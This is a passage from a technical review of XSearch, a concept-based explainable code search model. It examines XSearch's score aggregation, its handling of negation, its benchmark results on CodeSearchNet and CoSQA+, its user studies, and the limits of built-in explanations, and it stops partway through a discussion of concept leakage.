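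Some evidence on these rules comes from text search. In *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning*, Faltings, Wei and Bao (2025) split queries into terms joined by AND, OR and NOT, and scored documents against each term separately. For a query such as "dog" AND "cat" AND "mouse", one document covered all three topics and three others each lacked one. Across all their three-term queries, nDCG@10 averaged 0.97 when they added or multiplied the scores for AND, and 0.92 when they took the minimum. Random scores gave about 0.7.

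For queries that contain only AND, adding ranks documents in the same order as averaging, so this result favours XSearch's rule over the minimum. However, a language model wrote the documents to fit the terms, so the complete ones probably matched every term well. There may have been few difficult cases, where a complete document matches moderately and an incomplete one matches very well. The sum also did well even though it was used for both AND and OR, which suggests that the test didn't depend much on distinguishing them.

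Faltings and colleagues also found that some terms generally get higher scores than others, which biases a ranking towards documents that match those terms. This affects every rule, including the minimum. If scores for "overwrite existing keys" rarely exceed 0.5 while those for "merge two dictionaries" rarely fall below 0.6, the minimum will nearly always be the score for overwriting, and how well a snippet merges dictionaries will rarely affect the result.

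*NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on QUEST, a set of queries that combine conditions on Wikipedia articles. The results are given as mean average precision, which is higher when the relevant documents are nearer the top. With the encoder BGE-Large, the ordinary score for the whole query, which ignores its logical structure, reached 0.065. Scoring each concept separately did worse, reaching 0.056 with the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, and 0.054 with products.

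Vexler and colleagues got better results by keeping the score for the whole query, $s_q$, in the formula. For two concepts with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, they usually rank by $2s_q-\max(s_A,s_B)$, which lowers a document's score if it matches one concept much better than the full query. On queries with two required conditions, this raised mean average precision from 0.038 to 0.053. However, it also makes the ranking harder to explain, because the whole-query score has no readable parts.

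The best evidence for using the minimum comes from a different task. *GRADE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of multi-step questions from the similarity between each question and the passages needed to answer it. In the sports domain, the lowest similarity was about 29% better than the average similarity at tracking how often systems answered correctly. According to the paper, when every passage is necessary, the one that is hardest to find limits the result. A programmer who needs every requirement met is in a similar position, though this result concerns predicting difficulty rather than ranking documents.

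None of these studies tested XSearch itself, and its published ablation varies the training but not the averaging rule. Taking the minimum would also be risky if the query mentions something that the right code leaves out, since that one weak match would determine the score. A product or a power mean seems more promising, but either would need testing on code search.

### Two concepts on one line

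XSearch chooses the best line for each concept independently, so two concepts can share a line, which is sometimes correct. In Python, for example, `base.update(extra)` both merges two dictionaries and overwrites existing keys, so both concepts should match that line. The optimal transport method of Swanson and colleagues limits how much each part of a document can match, so it could force one of the two concepts onto a less suitable line.

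But sharing can also give a snippet credit twice for the same evidence. Compare these two lines:

```
merged = {**base, **extra}
merged = {**extra, **base}
```

When both dictionaries contain a key, Python keeps the later value. The first line therefore overwrites the values from `base`, as the query requires, while the second keeps them. The two lines contain the same tokens in a different order, and XSearch averages the token embeddings of each line. The averages will differ somewhat because the transformer takes word order into account, but both lines could easily match both concepts well. The user would then see two strong links to a line that meets only one requirement. Because the links show only whole lines, the user couldn't tell which part of the line mattered.

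### Similarity cannot express exclusion

In the running example, snippet A contains both of snippet B's lines and adds `if key not in base:`. As in ColBERT, the added line can lower the score only by changing the embeddings of the code around it. A's second match can be as low as 0.3 only if the added line reduces the similarity between `base[key] = value` and "overwrite existing keys" from 0.8 to 0.3 or less.

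In one example from Liu and colleagues, XSearch does rank the overwriting snippet first, so the transformer can sometimes do this. But the training may not help much, because general text models often treat "does not overwrite existing keys" as similar to "overwrite existing keys". If the model that selects hard negatives makes this mistake, it will assign a low difficulty to code that protects existing keys, and XSearch will rarely train on such cases.

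The problem is worse when the query excludes something. For "merge two dictionaries without overwriting existing keys", the wanted snippet is now A. XSearch would probably still mark "overwriting existing keys" as a concept and raise a snippet's score for lines that overwrite them. The formula cannot lower a snippet's score because of a match, so the word "without" can only have an effect by changing the embeddings.

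Embeddings often fail to make this distinction. In an example from Vexler and colleagues, an image model scored the same picture 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe". *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested four text embedding models on 3,452 queries that exclude a subject. Each query had one correct document and one about the excluded subject, and the latter appeared in the top five for 73% to 89% of queries, depending on the model. Documents about the excluded subject look similar to the query because the query mentions that subject.

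Their remedy is to subtract a penalty. A language model extracts the excluded part of the query, $q_{\text{trap}}$, and the new score is

$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

For example, one query is for the location of Friday Harbor Airport, without mention of Dayton International Airport. Suppose a page on Dayton scores 0.90 for the full query and 1.00 for the excluded part, while the correct page scores 0.85 and 0.30. With $\beta$ set to 0.3, the scores become 0.60 and 0.76, so the correct page ranks higher.

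With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, this setting reduced the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five from 89% to 54%, while the correct document stayed in the top five for 94% of queries. A stronger penalty removes more excluded documents but also some correct ones. With $\beta$ at 1, excluded documents appeared near the top for 3% to 4% of queries, averaged over several cutoffs, but correct documents appeared there for 78% to 84%.

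XSearch could use a similar penalty and still explain its score, with the penalty shown as one negative entry. But a penalty for similarity also affects documents that mention the excluded subject for good reasons. Kim and colleagues found this with correct pages that briefly named the excluded entity. In code, the line `if key not in base:` refers to existing keys in order to protect them, so the penalty could lower the score of the snippet the user wants.

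Low similarity doesn't distinguish a snippet that contradicts a requirement from one that is unrelated to it. Snippet A contradicts the requirement to overwrite existing keys, but it might get the same 0.3 as a function that prints a log. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) separates these cases by using a language model to split a question into requirements and mark each possible answer as "satisfies", "violates" or "not stated" for each one. This handles exclusions better than cosine similarity does, but it needs a model call for every candidate. A model also makes the final choice from all the verdicts together, so users can't recompute it as they can an average.

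### Adding logical form to the embeddings

NS-IR, the method in *Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025), translates queries and documents into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). A question about methods of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that do not involve prompt engineering becomes

$$\text{RAGMethod}(x)\land\neg\text{InvolvesPromptEngineering}(x)$$

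A dense retriever first finds 100 candidate documents, and GPT-4o translates the query and these documents. NS-IR then computes two new similarity scores for each document and reranks the documents by the sum of the two scores.

For the first score, NS-IR uses optimal transport to align the words of the query with the words of its logical form. It combines this alignment with the word embeddings of both versions to produce a new query embedding, and does the same for the document. The score is the similarity between the two new embeddings.

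The second score gives the logical symbols a more direct role. For each symbol or word $j$ in the logical form, NS-IR takes a weighted average over the words $i$ of the original text:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}\left(\mathbf{h}_i+\sigma_{ji}\mathbf{z}_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ are the embeddings of text word $i$ and logical symbol $j$, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is an attention weight. If $j$ is a connective that does not align with word $i$, $\sigma_{ji}$ is −1 for "not" and 1 for the other connectives. Otherwise $\sigma_{ji}$ is 0. Averaging the results over the logical form gives the embedding for the second score.

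The researchers tested NS-IR on NegConstraint, a set of 366 queries with exclusions, such as a request to introduce Allen Ginsberg's works without mentioning "Howl". Mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 36.3 for the original retriever to 40.8 with the first score, 47.8 with the second and 53.3 with both. But InteR, which uses a language model to rewrite the query, reached 52.3 without logical translation. NS-IR also improved results on ordinary search tasks, so not all of its benefit comes from handling exclusions.

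NS-IR subtracts the embedding of the symbol "¬" from the embeddings of some words, rather than checking whether a document satisfies the logical form. Nothing guarantees that this lowers the score of documents about "Howl". In an example from the paper, the symbol increases attention to "Ginsberg" and reduces attention to "Howl", as intended, but one example is weak evidence of a general rule.

The method is also only partly explainable. Users could read the logical form, but the score is the sum of two opaque similarities and has no separate part for each condition. If a document ranked low, users couldn't tell whether it violated the exclusion or didn't discuss the main subject. Translating up to 100 documents with a commercial language model adds expense.

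### Concepts in the score or only in training

A model with "concept" in its name does not necessarily use concepts in its score. Of two image-search models from 2026, AutoConcept includes concept scores in its ranking formula, while ConceptFormer uses concepts in training and drops them before it searches.

*AutoConcept* (Wang and Wu, 2026) handles searches that combine a picture with a requested change, such as the same dress with longer sleeves. An existing model finds 100 candidates, and AutoConcept reranks them using named concepts such as "striped" or "V-neck". Most of these concepts come from descriptions of other products in the same category, and AutoConcept activates the ones similar to the requested change. It also keeps a small set of concepts to avoid.

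AutoConcept compares each active concept with the candidate's product description. If $s^+$ is the best match with a wanted concept, $s^-$ the best match with an unwanted one and $s_{\text{base}}$ the original score, then

$$s_{\text{concept}}=w_q s_{\text{base}}+w_p s^+-w_n s^-$$

$$s=(1-\lambda)s_{\text{base}}+\lambda s_{\text{concept}}$$

The weights depend on the query. They give the concepts more influence when the active concepts closely match the query and the original model scores no document clearly above the others.

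Suppose $s_{\text{base}}$ is 0.5, $s^+$ is 0.8 and $s^-$ is 0.4, with weights $w_q=0.5$, $w_p=0.4$, $w_n=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The original score then contributes 0.375 in total, the wanted concept adds 0.16 and the unwanted one subtracts 0.02, for a final score of 0.515. The user can see how much each concept changed the score, but most of the score still comes from an opaque model.

AutoConcept takes the maximum over concepts, whereas XSearch averages over them. A dress that matches "striped" perfectly gets the full $s^+$ even if it matches no other wanted concept, so AutoConcept penalizes missing requirements even less than XSearch does. On the FashionIQ dataset, the right item was in the top ten for 13.8% of queries with the maximum and 12.4% with an average, compared with 11.3% before reranking. Wang and Wu attribute the maximum's advantage to how few concepts fit any one item. Many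 of the concepts come from other products rather than from the user's requirements, so this result doesn't support using the maximum for explicit requirements.

The formula can penalize unwanted concepts, but removing this penalty changed almost nothing in this test. AutoConcept also matches concepts with text and never checks them against the picture. If a shop lists a blue dress as red, the explanation "matches red" will be wrong about the dress, even though it correctly describes the score.

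*ConceptFormer* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds document pages from their images. Its concepts are of a different kind, and none of them has a name. During training, a vision-language model marks the regions of a page that help to answer a query. The retriever gets more concept tokens when these regions cover more of the page, with a median of 50. It computes an embedding for each token from the query and the page together, then averages these embeddings into one, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$.

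Training compares two rankings of the same pages, one based on the query's embedding and one on $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$. It converts the scores in each into probabilities, $P_q$ and $P_c$, and adds a penalty for the difference between them to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{pages}}+\lambda\sum_d P_q(d)\log\frac{P_q(d)}{P_c(d)}$$

If the query gives three pages probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the concepts give them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.085. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

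At search time, ConceptFormer drops the concepts and ranks pages by the similarity of the query and page embeddings, as any dense retriever does. Keeping the concepts would mean running the network on every pair of query and page, as a cross-encoder does. Search stays fast as a result, but there are no concept scores to display.

The concepts may still improve the embeddings. Across six datasets, the average nDCG@10 was 76.0 with the concept penalty and 74.2 without it. But the improvement depended on the weight $\lambda$. Of the five weights Peng and colleagues tried, only 0.2 gave a clear improvement, and three of the others gave slightly worse results than no penalty.

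Peng and colleagues also display heat maps of the page regions that contribute most to a match. For a question about New Zealand's semifinal score in the 2011 Cricket World Cup, ConceptFormer's map highlighted the title with the year and the part of a chart with the score. These maps show how the trained retriever responds to the page, but they don't show which concepts produced the relevance score. The researchers draw the same kind of map for a retriever trained without concepts.

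## What concept matching gains and loses in tests

Liu and colleagues tested XSearch on two datasets. In CodeSearchNet, which they also used to train it, each query is a function's own documentation, and only that function counts as correct. In CoSQA+, the queries are questions that people typed into Bing, such as "python os check if folder exists and create otherwise", and a question can have several correct answers. CoSQA+ is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its data differ systematically from the training data.

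### Results on familiar and unfamiliar queries

The comparison covers eight dense retrievers, all fine-tuned on CodeSearchNet. Six are small encoders, including GraphCodeBERT, the model XSearch builds on. The other two are language models for code with 7 billion parameters, 56 times as many as XSearch. The table gives the MRR of XSearch and six of the others:

| Model | CodeSearchNet, mean of six languages | CoSQA+ |
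|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.713 | 0.020 |
| CodeBERT | 0.692 | 0.018 |
| CoCoSoDa | 0.775 | 0.028 |
| RAPID | 0.760 | 0.054 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 0.690 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 0.718 | 0.240 |
| XSearch | 0.714 | 0.332 |

On CodeSearchNet, XSearch does about as well as GraphCodeBERT, its base model. It scores a little higher in Ruby, JavaScript and Python, 0.045 lower in PHP, and almost the same in Go and Java. Building the explanation into the score therefore caused no overall loss in performance. However, at least one other model beats XSearch in every language, by 0.03 to 0.11, and a team whose queries look like documentation would get better rankings from CoCoSoDa.

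XSearch comes first on CoSQA+ by a wide margin. If the first correct snippet were always in third place, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) would be about 0.33, and if it were always in 50th place, the MRR would be 0.02.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse of the small encoders to a shortcut. In CodeSearchNet, a function's name often repeats its documentation, so a model can do well by matching the query to the name. Their evidence is that CodeBERT's attention concentrates on the first tokens of the code, where the name is. Raw attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, and renaming the functions and scoring them again would be more convincing. They checked the 7B Qwen model directly, but only on one query. Given a query for code that turns a string into a dictionary, the model returned code that splits the string and prints it. Masking the word "dictionaries" barely changed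 the query's embedding.

### Stronger baselines on CoSQA+

An MRR of 0.02 is a very low score to beat, and other studies suggest that dense retrievers can do much better on this benchmark. In *CoSQA+*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe building it from 20,604 Bing queries and a large set of Python functions from CodeSearchNet, so for a model trained on CodeSearchNet, mainly the wording of the queries is new. Three code search models picked 20 candidate functions for each query. A system of language-model agents then labelled each query-function pair, writing and running test programs when the match was unclear, as it was for a third of the pairs. Its labels were right for 93.9% of 1,000 checked pairs, compared with 89.1% for Python experts who did not run tests.

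Functions outside a query's 20 candidates count as wrong even if they would work. This probably lowers every model's score. The drop may be largest for models that search differently from the three that picked the candidates, and XSearch could be such a model.

In Gong and colleagues' own tests, a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on CodeSearchNet reached an MRR of 0.175, almost ten times what it got in the XSearch comparison. Its role in picking the candidates gave it an advantage. But all-mpnet-base-v2, a general text model with no such role, reached 0.172. XSearch uses this model during training to choose hard negatives.

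The usual fine-tuning on CodeSearchNet is one likely reason for the low scores, since all of XSearch's small baselines had undergone it. In *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), UniXcoder, another small encoder, scored 0.211 on web queries as released but 0.049 after this fine-tuning. The same training greatly improved most of the large language models.

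| Model | CoSQA+ MRR | Snippets in the collection | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.018 | 51,516 | Liu and colleagues |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.175 | 132,952 | Gong and colleagues |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.172 | 132,952 | Gong and colleagues |
| UniXcoder, as released | 0.211 | 60,576 | Chen and colleagues |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 0.049 | 60,576 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.296 | 60,576 | Chen and colleagues |
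| XSearch | 0.332 | 51,516 | Liu and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the collections differ and Chen and colleagues used an earlier version of the benchmark with different labels. Even XSearch and the 7B models may not have been tested on the same collection. The 7B scores in the XSearch paper match Chen and colleagues' results to three decimals on both datasets, which suggests that they come from that study and its larger collection. In that study, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Coder did better than the 7B version, scoring 0.741 on CodeSearchNet, above XSearch, and 0.296 on CoSQA+, not far below it.

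XSearch's result is still impressive for a model with 125 million parameters. But its advantage over a sensible alternative seems to be roughly 10% to 90%, rather than the factor of 15 that Liu and colleagues report.

The XSearch paper also reports mean multi-choice reciprocal rank, which adds little. XSearch scores highest on both this measure and MRR. The measure's printed formula is equivalent to MRR, but the reported values are lower (0.242 for XSearch), so at least one of the two definitions must be incomplete.

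### Missing late-interaction models

XSearch resembles ColBERT, a late-interaction model, in that it stores several embeddings for each function and adds up the best matches. None of the eight baselines uses late interaction, so part of XSearch's gain could come from this kind of scoring rather than from concepts. *LIR* (2025), the announcement of a workshop on late-interaction models, describes them as especially strong on unfamiliar data, where they often beat other models of similar size.

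*DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) presents a dense model and a late-interaction model from the same developers, and their results give an idea of how large the effect can be. On a search test with long documents in 13 languages, the late-interaction model averaged 77.9 nDCG@10 and the dense model 51.6. Long documents are unusually hard for a single embedding, so the gap may be much smaller for short functions. On a group of code search tasks, an existing late-interaction model averaged 63.3 and an existing dense model 57.5, but those two differ in more than their scoring. The fairest baseline for XSearch would be a ColBERT model built on GraphCodeBERT and trained on the same pairs without concept labels.

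Newer dense models are also missing. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) reports results for small general-purpose models on the original CoSQA, which supplied the queries for CoSQA+. Seven of them scored between 32.6 and 37.0 in nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. These scores can't be compared with an MRR from another collection, but they show that small dense retrievers do not generally fail on web queries about code.

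Even much larger models do poorly on harder tasks. In *CORE-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored an nDCG@10 of 71.7 on code understanding but only 20.3 on finding the code to edit in response to a reported issue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover search across large repositories.

XSearch's two thresholds were chosen on the Python test set of CodeSearchNet, which should have stayed unused until the final evaluation. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, since two thresholds can't be fitted closely to nearly 15,000 queries and nearby values gave almost the same results. It affects the Python score directly, but the CoSQA+ score only to the extent that the same thresholds suit both datasets.

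### Telling a correct snippet from a near copy

Unlike CoSQA+, the benchmark in *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tests the situation in the running example, where two snippets differ in one line and only one does what the query asks. Each of its 939 Python tasks has a correct function and up to four faulty copies that differ from it by a single edit, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check. Kapoor and Khan ran every function against a set of tests to confirm that the correct ones pass and the faulty ones fail.

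They then tested 23 dense embedding configurations and BM25. The best system, Gemini Embedding 2, always had a working function among its top ten results but ranked one first for only 33.1% of the queries. Choosing at random among the five versions would succeed about 20% of the time. Across the four leading systems, 91.5% to 99.4% of the wrong results ranked first were faulty copies of the right function, so these systems find the right topic almost perfectly but barely distinguish working code from faulty code.

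Kapoor and Khan planted the faulty copies, so the 33.1% doesn't estimate how often real searches go wrong. But it shows that the problem XSearch addresses persists in much larger and newer models. XSearch has no published result on this benchmark. It might do better when an edit removes a line that a concept needs. But changing a comparison sign would alter only one token, and because a line's embedding is an average of its tokens' embeddings, both versions could get nearly the same score and the same highlighted lines.

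### Where XSearch fails

Liu and colleagues examined 93 queries from CodeSearchNet on which XSearch failed:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The query contains a concept that the correct code doesn't implement | 32.3% |
| The query's concepts collapse into one | 22.6% |
| XSearch links a concept to the wrong code | 15.1% |
| XSearch misses a concept | 11.8% |
| Other causes | 18.3% |

In the paper's example of the most common cause, the query mentions "relevant SQL info", which has no counterpart in the correct function. Replacing that phrase with a description of what the code does made the function match every concept and raised its score substantially.

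The XSearch paper attributes these failures to strictness and argues that a low score is less misleading than a high score for code that can't be shown to meet a stated requirement. This is reasonable if the user looks at the score. But a concept missing from all candidates would lower all their scores without changing their order. XSearch ranks the wrong code first only if that code matches the extra concept better. Suppose the correct function matches three concepts at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another function matches each at 0.7. The averages are 0.67 and 0.70, so the wrong function ranks higher.

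Scoring by the weakest match would make this worse. It could still be the better rule if every phrase in a query were a real requirement, but documentation often includes background, so many of its phrases are not requirements.

Another third of the failures (34.4%) occurred before matching, when XSearch merged concepts or missed them. If XSearch reduces a query to one concept, it compares a single average embedding with the best line of each function, and can do worse than a dense retriever that encodes the whole function. Users can easily notice this mistake in the display, since they would see only one concept after asking for two things.

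### Which parts of the training matter

To find out what each part of the training contributes, Liu and colleagues trained versions of XSearch with parts removed. The values are averages over the six languages of CodeSearchNet:

| Version | MRR |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.714 |
| Matching loss only, with all tokens treated as part of a concept | 0.661 |
| Both kinds of loss, but wrong spans only from the same function | 0.033 |
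| Marking losses only | 0.004 |

The matching loss accounts for most of the improvement. Learning which tokens belong to concepts, together with the grammatical types of code tokens, adds about 0.05. Without the matching loss, the model can mark the important words but is not trained to give a concept and its code similar embeddings.

The third row is the most informative. If all the wrong spans come from the same function as the right one, the model learns which line of that function fits a concept, but it doesn't learn that lines in other functions fit the concept worse. It could therefore link concepts to sensible lines within every function and still be useless at ranking functions.

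All of these versions were tested on CodeSearchNet, where XSearch does no better than GraphCodeBERT, so there is no advantage to explain. The relevant experiment for CoSQA+ replaced GPT-4o's labels with automatic pseudo-labels. To create them, Liu and colleagues grouped the pretrained GraphCodeBERT's token embeddings into query concepts, averaged the embeddings of each code line, and matched each concept to the nearest line. A model trained on these pseudo-labels, with the same architecture and losses, reached an MRR of 0.136 on CoSQA+.

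Switching to concept matching raises the score from GraphCodeBERT's 0.020 to 0.136, and GPT-4o's labels add another 0.196. By this count, the labels account for almost two thirds of the improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that both the architecture and the supervision contribute, and the numbers support this. But the general text model and the released UniXcoder scored above 0.136 on larger collections, so there is no sign that the architecture alone beats a well-chosen ordinary retriever.

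The labels also give XSearch an advantage over every baseline, because they carry some of the information about code in GPT-4o, a much larger language model. A dense retriever could also be trained on GPT-4o's output, such as plain-language descriptions of each function. Without that comparison, it remains unclear how much of the 0.196 comes from using concepts and how much from training on GPT-4o's output.

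### Costs of labelling, searching and storage

Labelling is a one-time cost. GPT-4o's output passed the automatic checks on the first attempt for 73% of the pairs and within two retries for 97%. If each of the three labelling steps takes one request, the full training set of about 908,000 pairs needs at least 2.7 million requests. Gong and colleagues paid about $257 to label 412,080 pairs with the language model DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, labelling XSearch's training data would cost less than $600. GPT-4o is more expensive, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A team in another field, such as law, would first have to decide what counts as a concept there and check that a language model can label it reliably. LIME would work on that team's existing ranker straight away.

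At search time, XSearch is slower than its base model but much lighter than a 7B model:

| | GraphCodeBERT | XSearch | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per query | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 0.10 s |
| Graphics memory | 2.1 GB | 2.3 GB | 28.5 GB |

Storage grows more, because XSearch keeps an embedding for each relevant line instead of one per function. Assume that each of the 51,516 snippets in its CoSQA+ test has 12 such lines, and that an embedding consists of 768 numbers of four bytes each:

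$$51{,}516\times 768\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.16\ \text{GB}$$

$$51{,}516\times 12\times 768\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.9\ \text{GB}$$

Either index fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but for 100 million functions they would take about 0.3 and 3.7 terabytes. Large systems could limit memory use by compressing the embeddings, as ColBERTv2 does, or by using XSearch only to rerank candidates from a faster model.

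### Programmers with and without concept links

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They recruited 20 students and researchers from four universities, paired them by similar background, and split each pair between two groups. Both groups did the same 20 tasks. In each task, participants had to pick the only one of five Python functions that did what the query described. The four wrong functions were GraphCodeBERT's highest-ranked wrong results, so they looked plausible. One group saw only the query and the functions, while the other also saw the query's concepts and the lines of code XSearch had linked to them.

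| | Code only | With concept links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 69.5% | 80.0% |
| Total time | 2,863 s | 1,775 s |

Participants with the links got 16.0 tasks right on average, compared with 13.9 for those without them, and took 38% less time. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.03 for accuracy and 0.02 for time). In interviews, people without the links said they had often gone wrong by choosing code that shared keywords with the query. The dictionary example was one of the tasks.

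The study's results by experience level deserve less weight. Intermediate programmers were 45% accurate without links and 85% accurate with them, which Liu and colleagues describe as a "leveling up" effect. But the overall averages are only possible if each group had a single intermediate programmer, so the comparison is between two people. The averages also imply that there were three experts in the group without links and five in the group with them, even though the groups were matched.

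This imbalance doesn't explain the main result. With the same mix of experience as the group without links, the group with links would have been about 79% accurate and taken 34% less time. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the more experienced participants. Novices were right 76% of the time with links and 75% without, though they were 23% faster with links.

The study can't show that built-in explanations are better than post-hoc ones, because no participant saw a post-hoc explanation. The four wrong functions came from GraphCodeBERT's ranking, and both groups saw all five functions in the same order, so the links served as a reading aid. The same links from a separate tool would have helped just as much. A third group that saw post-hoc explanations, such as token-pair attributions for GraphCodeBERT, would have allowed a comparison.

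The tasks also came from CodeSearchNet, where XSearch's links should be most reliable. The tasks therefore don't test how well people do with wrong links on unfamiliar queries.

### Larger studies of concept displays

The control group had no help, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing which function the model favoured rather than from the reasons. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people that separate these effects. The classifiers in these experiments first detect named concepts, such as "striped chest", and then compute a label from them with a simple linear rule. Participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, or pictures of sparrows into two species. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

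| Help from the model | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came with the label alone. Adding the concepts raised accuracy by another two or three points, which was not significant in either task. For sparrows, though, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help.

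Concepts are supposed to help most when the model is wrong, and they did for emails. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. There was no significant difference for misclassified sparrows. About a third of the interactive group, who could change the concepts, never did. Without these people, the group reached 86% on sparrows, significantly more than the group with labels only. Those who chose to change the concepts may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding those who didn't made no difference for emails.

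They conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, when the concepts are easy to recognise, and when people work with them. Choosing code may meet these conditions better than sorting emails, since a programmer can check whether a line overwrites a key. XSearch's links also point to a place in the code, unlike the concept labels in these experiments. That could be why Liu and colleagues found a larger effect, although an estimate from 20 people is imprecise.

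The closest thing to a direct comparison for search itself is the study of EXS and ExDocS, which Anand and colleagues attribute to Polley and colleagues. People found ExDocS more interpretable than EXS's post-hoc explanations, but their opinions don't show whether either system led to better decisions.

Even experts' opinions can be a poor guide. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors highlighted images, each with a score for how faithful the highlights were to the image classifier, and asked whether they would recommend the classifier. People who knew the subject, such as doctors looking at chest X-rays, trusted classifiers whose highlights matched what they knew, whether the score was very high or very low. People without that knowledge tended to go by the score, although not all of those results were significant.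 The classifiers were imaginary and the scores extreme, so real behaviour may be less clear-cut. Still, experienced programmers might likewise approve of a link because they would have drawn it themselves.

### Ranking quality and explainability

XSearch matched its base model on CodeSearchNet and beat it on CoSQA+, so an explainable score doesn't have to make rankings worse. Among other designs, ILMART and ColBERT ranked somewhat worse than less restricted models, while Contriever ranked better with sparse features.

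Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, looked for a general relation by explaining five rankers with the same post-hoc method. They hid parts of each passage to find the sentence that affected its score most. Then they ranked the top ten passages again using only that sentence from each, and measured the agreement with the original order, a form of the sufficiency test. They repeated this with six short word windows per passage in place of the sentence. Agreement is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the new order is unrelated:

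| Model | Ranking quality, nDCG@10 | Agreement, one sentence | Agreement, word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.279 |
| TCT-ColBERT (dense) | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| MonoT5 (cross-encoder) | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.184 |
| MonoElectra (cross-encoder) | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.264 |

In this test, better rankings did not consistently come with better or worse explanations. MonoElectra ranked best and was nearly the easiest to explain. ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT, a dense retriever trained to imitate ColBERT, ranked equally well, but a single sentence preserved much more of ColBERT's order. Across individual queries, ranking quality correlated only weakly with agreement, and the correlation was negative for MonoT5.

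The measure captures only one side of explainability. Anyone can recompute BM25's scores exactly, but it gets 0.400 because a single sentence leaves out many of the words that BM25 counts. The results also depend on text length. When Pandian and colleagues repeated the test on full documents, TCT-ColBERT's agreement (0.242) was higher than ColBERT's (0.206), whereas ColBERT's was higher on passages.

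## How a built-in explanation can still mislead

Liu and colleagues call XSearch's explanations intrinsic because the links between concepts and lines of code also produce the score. The links do produce the score, and anyone can recompute snippet B's 0.85 from its matches of 0.9 and 0.8. If the second match were 0.3, the score would be 0.60.

But this guarantee covers only the last step, not how the model computed the 0.8. A user who sees "overwrite existing keys" linked to `base[key] = value` will assume that the 0.8 comes from that line and measures overwriting. Either assumption can be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

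### Lines that carry information from other lines

XSearch represents a line by the average of its token embeddings, but it computes those embeddings from the whole function. Each transformer layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors, so by the last layer, the vectors for `base[key] = value` can contain information from the function's name and all the other lines.

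Suppose snippet B is part of a function called `merge_overwrite`. If the model encoded the line alone, the line's match with "overwrite existing keys" might be only 0.3, with the other 0.5 coming from the function name. XSearch would still highlight only `base[key] = value`. Liu and colleagues blame other models' poor results on their reliance on function names, but a model that matches line by line could rely on them too, and its explanations could make this harder to see.

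Mixing also allows XSearch to rank B above A, because the extra condition in A can lower A's score only by changing the embedding of `base[key] = value`. The ranking is then correct, but the display is incomplete because it shows the user a weak match next to `base[key] = value` without showing that the line above caused it.

One remedy is to encode each part separately. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. Its model cuts out parts of an image and masks everything else, so the masked pixels cannot affect the prediction.

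Encoding each line of code alone would make the links exact but the ranking worse. Snippet A contains both of B's lines and one more, so A's best match for each concept would be at least as good as B's, and A could never rank below B. As a compromise, the model could encode each line together with the conditions and loops around it, and highlight all of them. Liu and colleagues did not test such a version or measure how much of a match comes from other lines.

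### Concept values with a second meaning

Researchers have studied a related problem, leakage, in concept bottleneck models, which compute a label only from predicted concepts such as "striped wings". Most of these models give each concept a soft value, which is a probability, rather than a hard value of 1 or 0, which records only whether the concept is present. The exact probability can carry extra information. Suppose a model gives "striped wings" a value of 0.91 for one bird species and 0.99 for another. A user would read both as "striped", but the final classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart.

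Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept value $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the label $y$ than the true value $c_i$ does:

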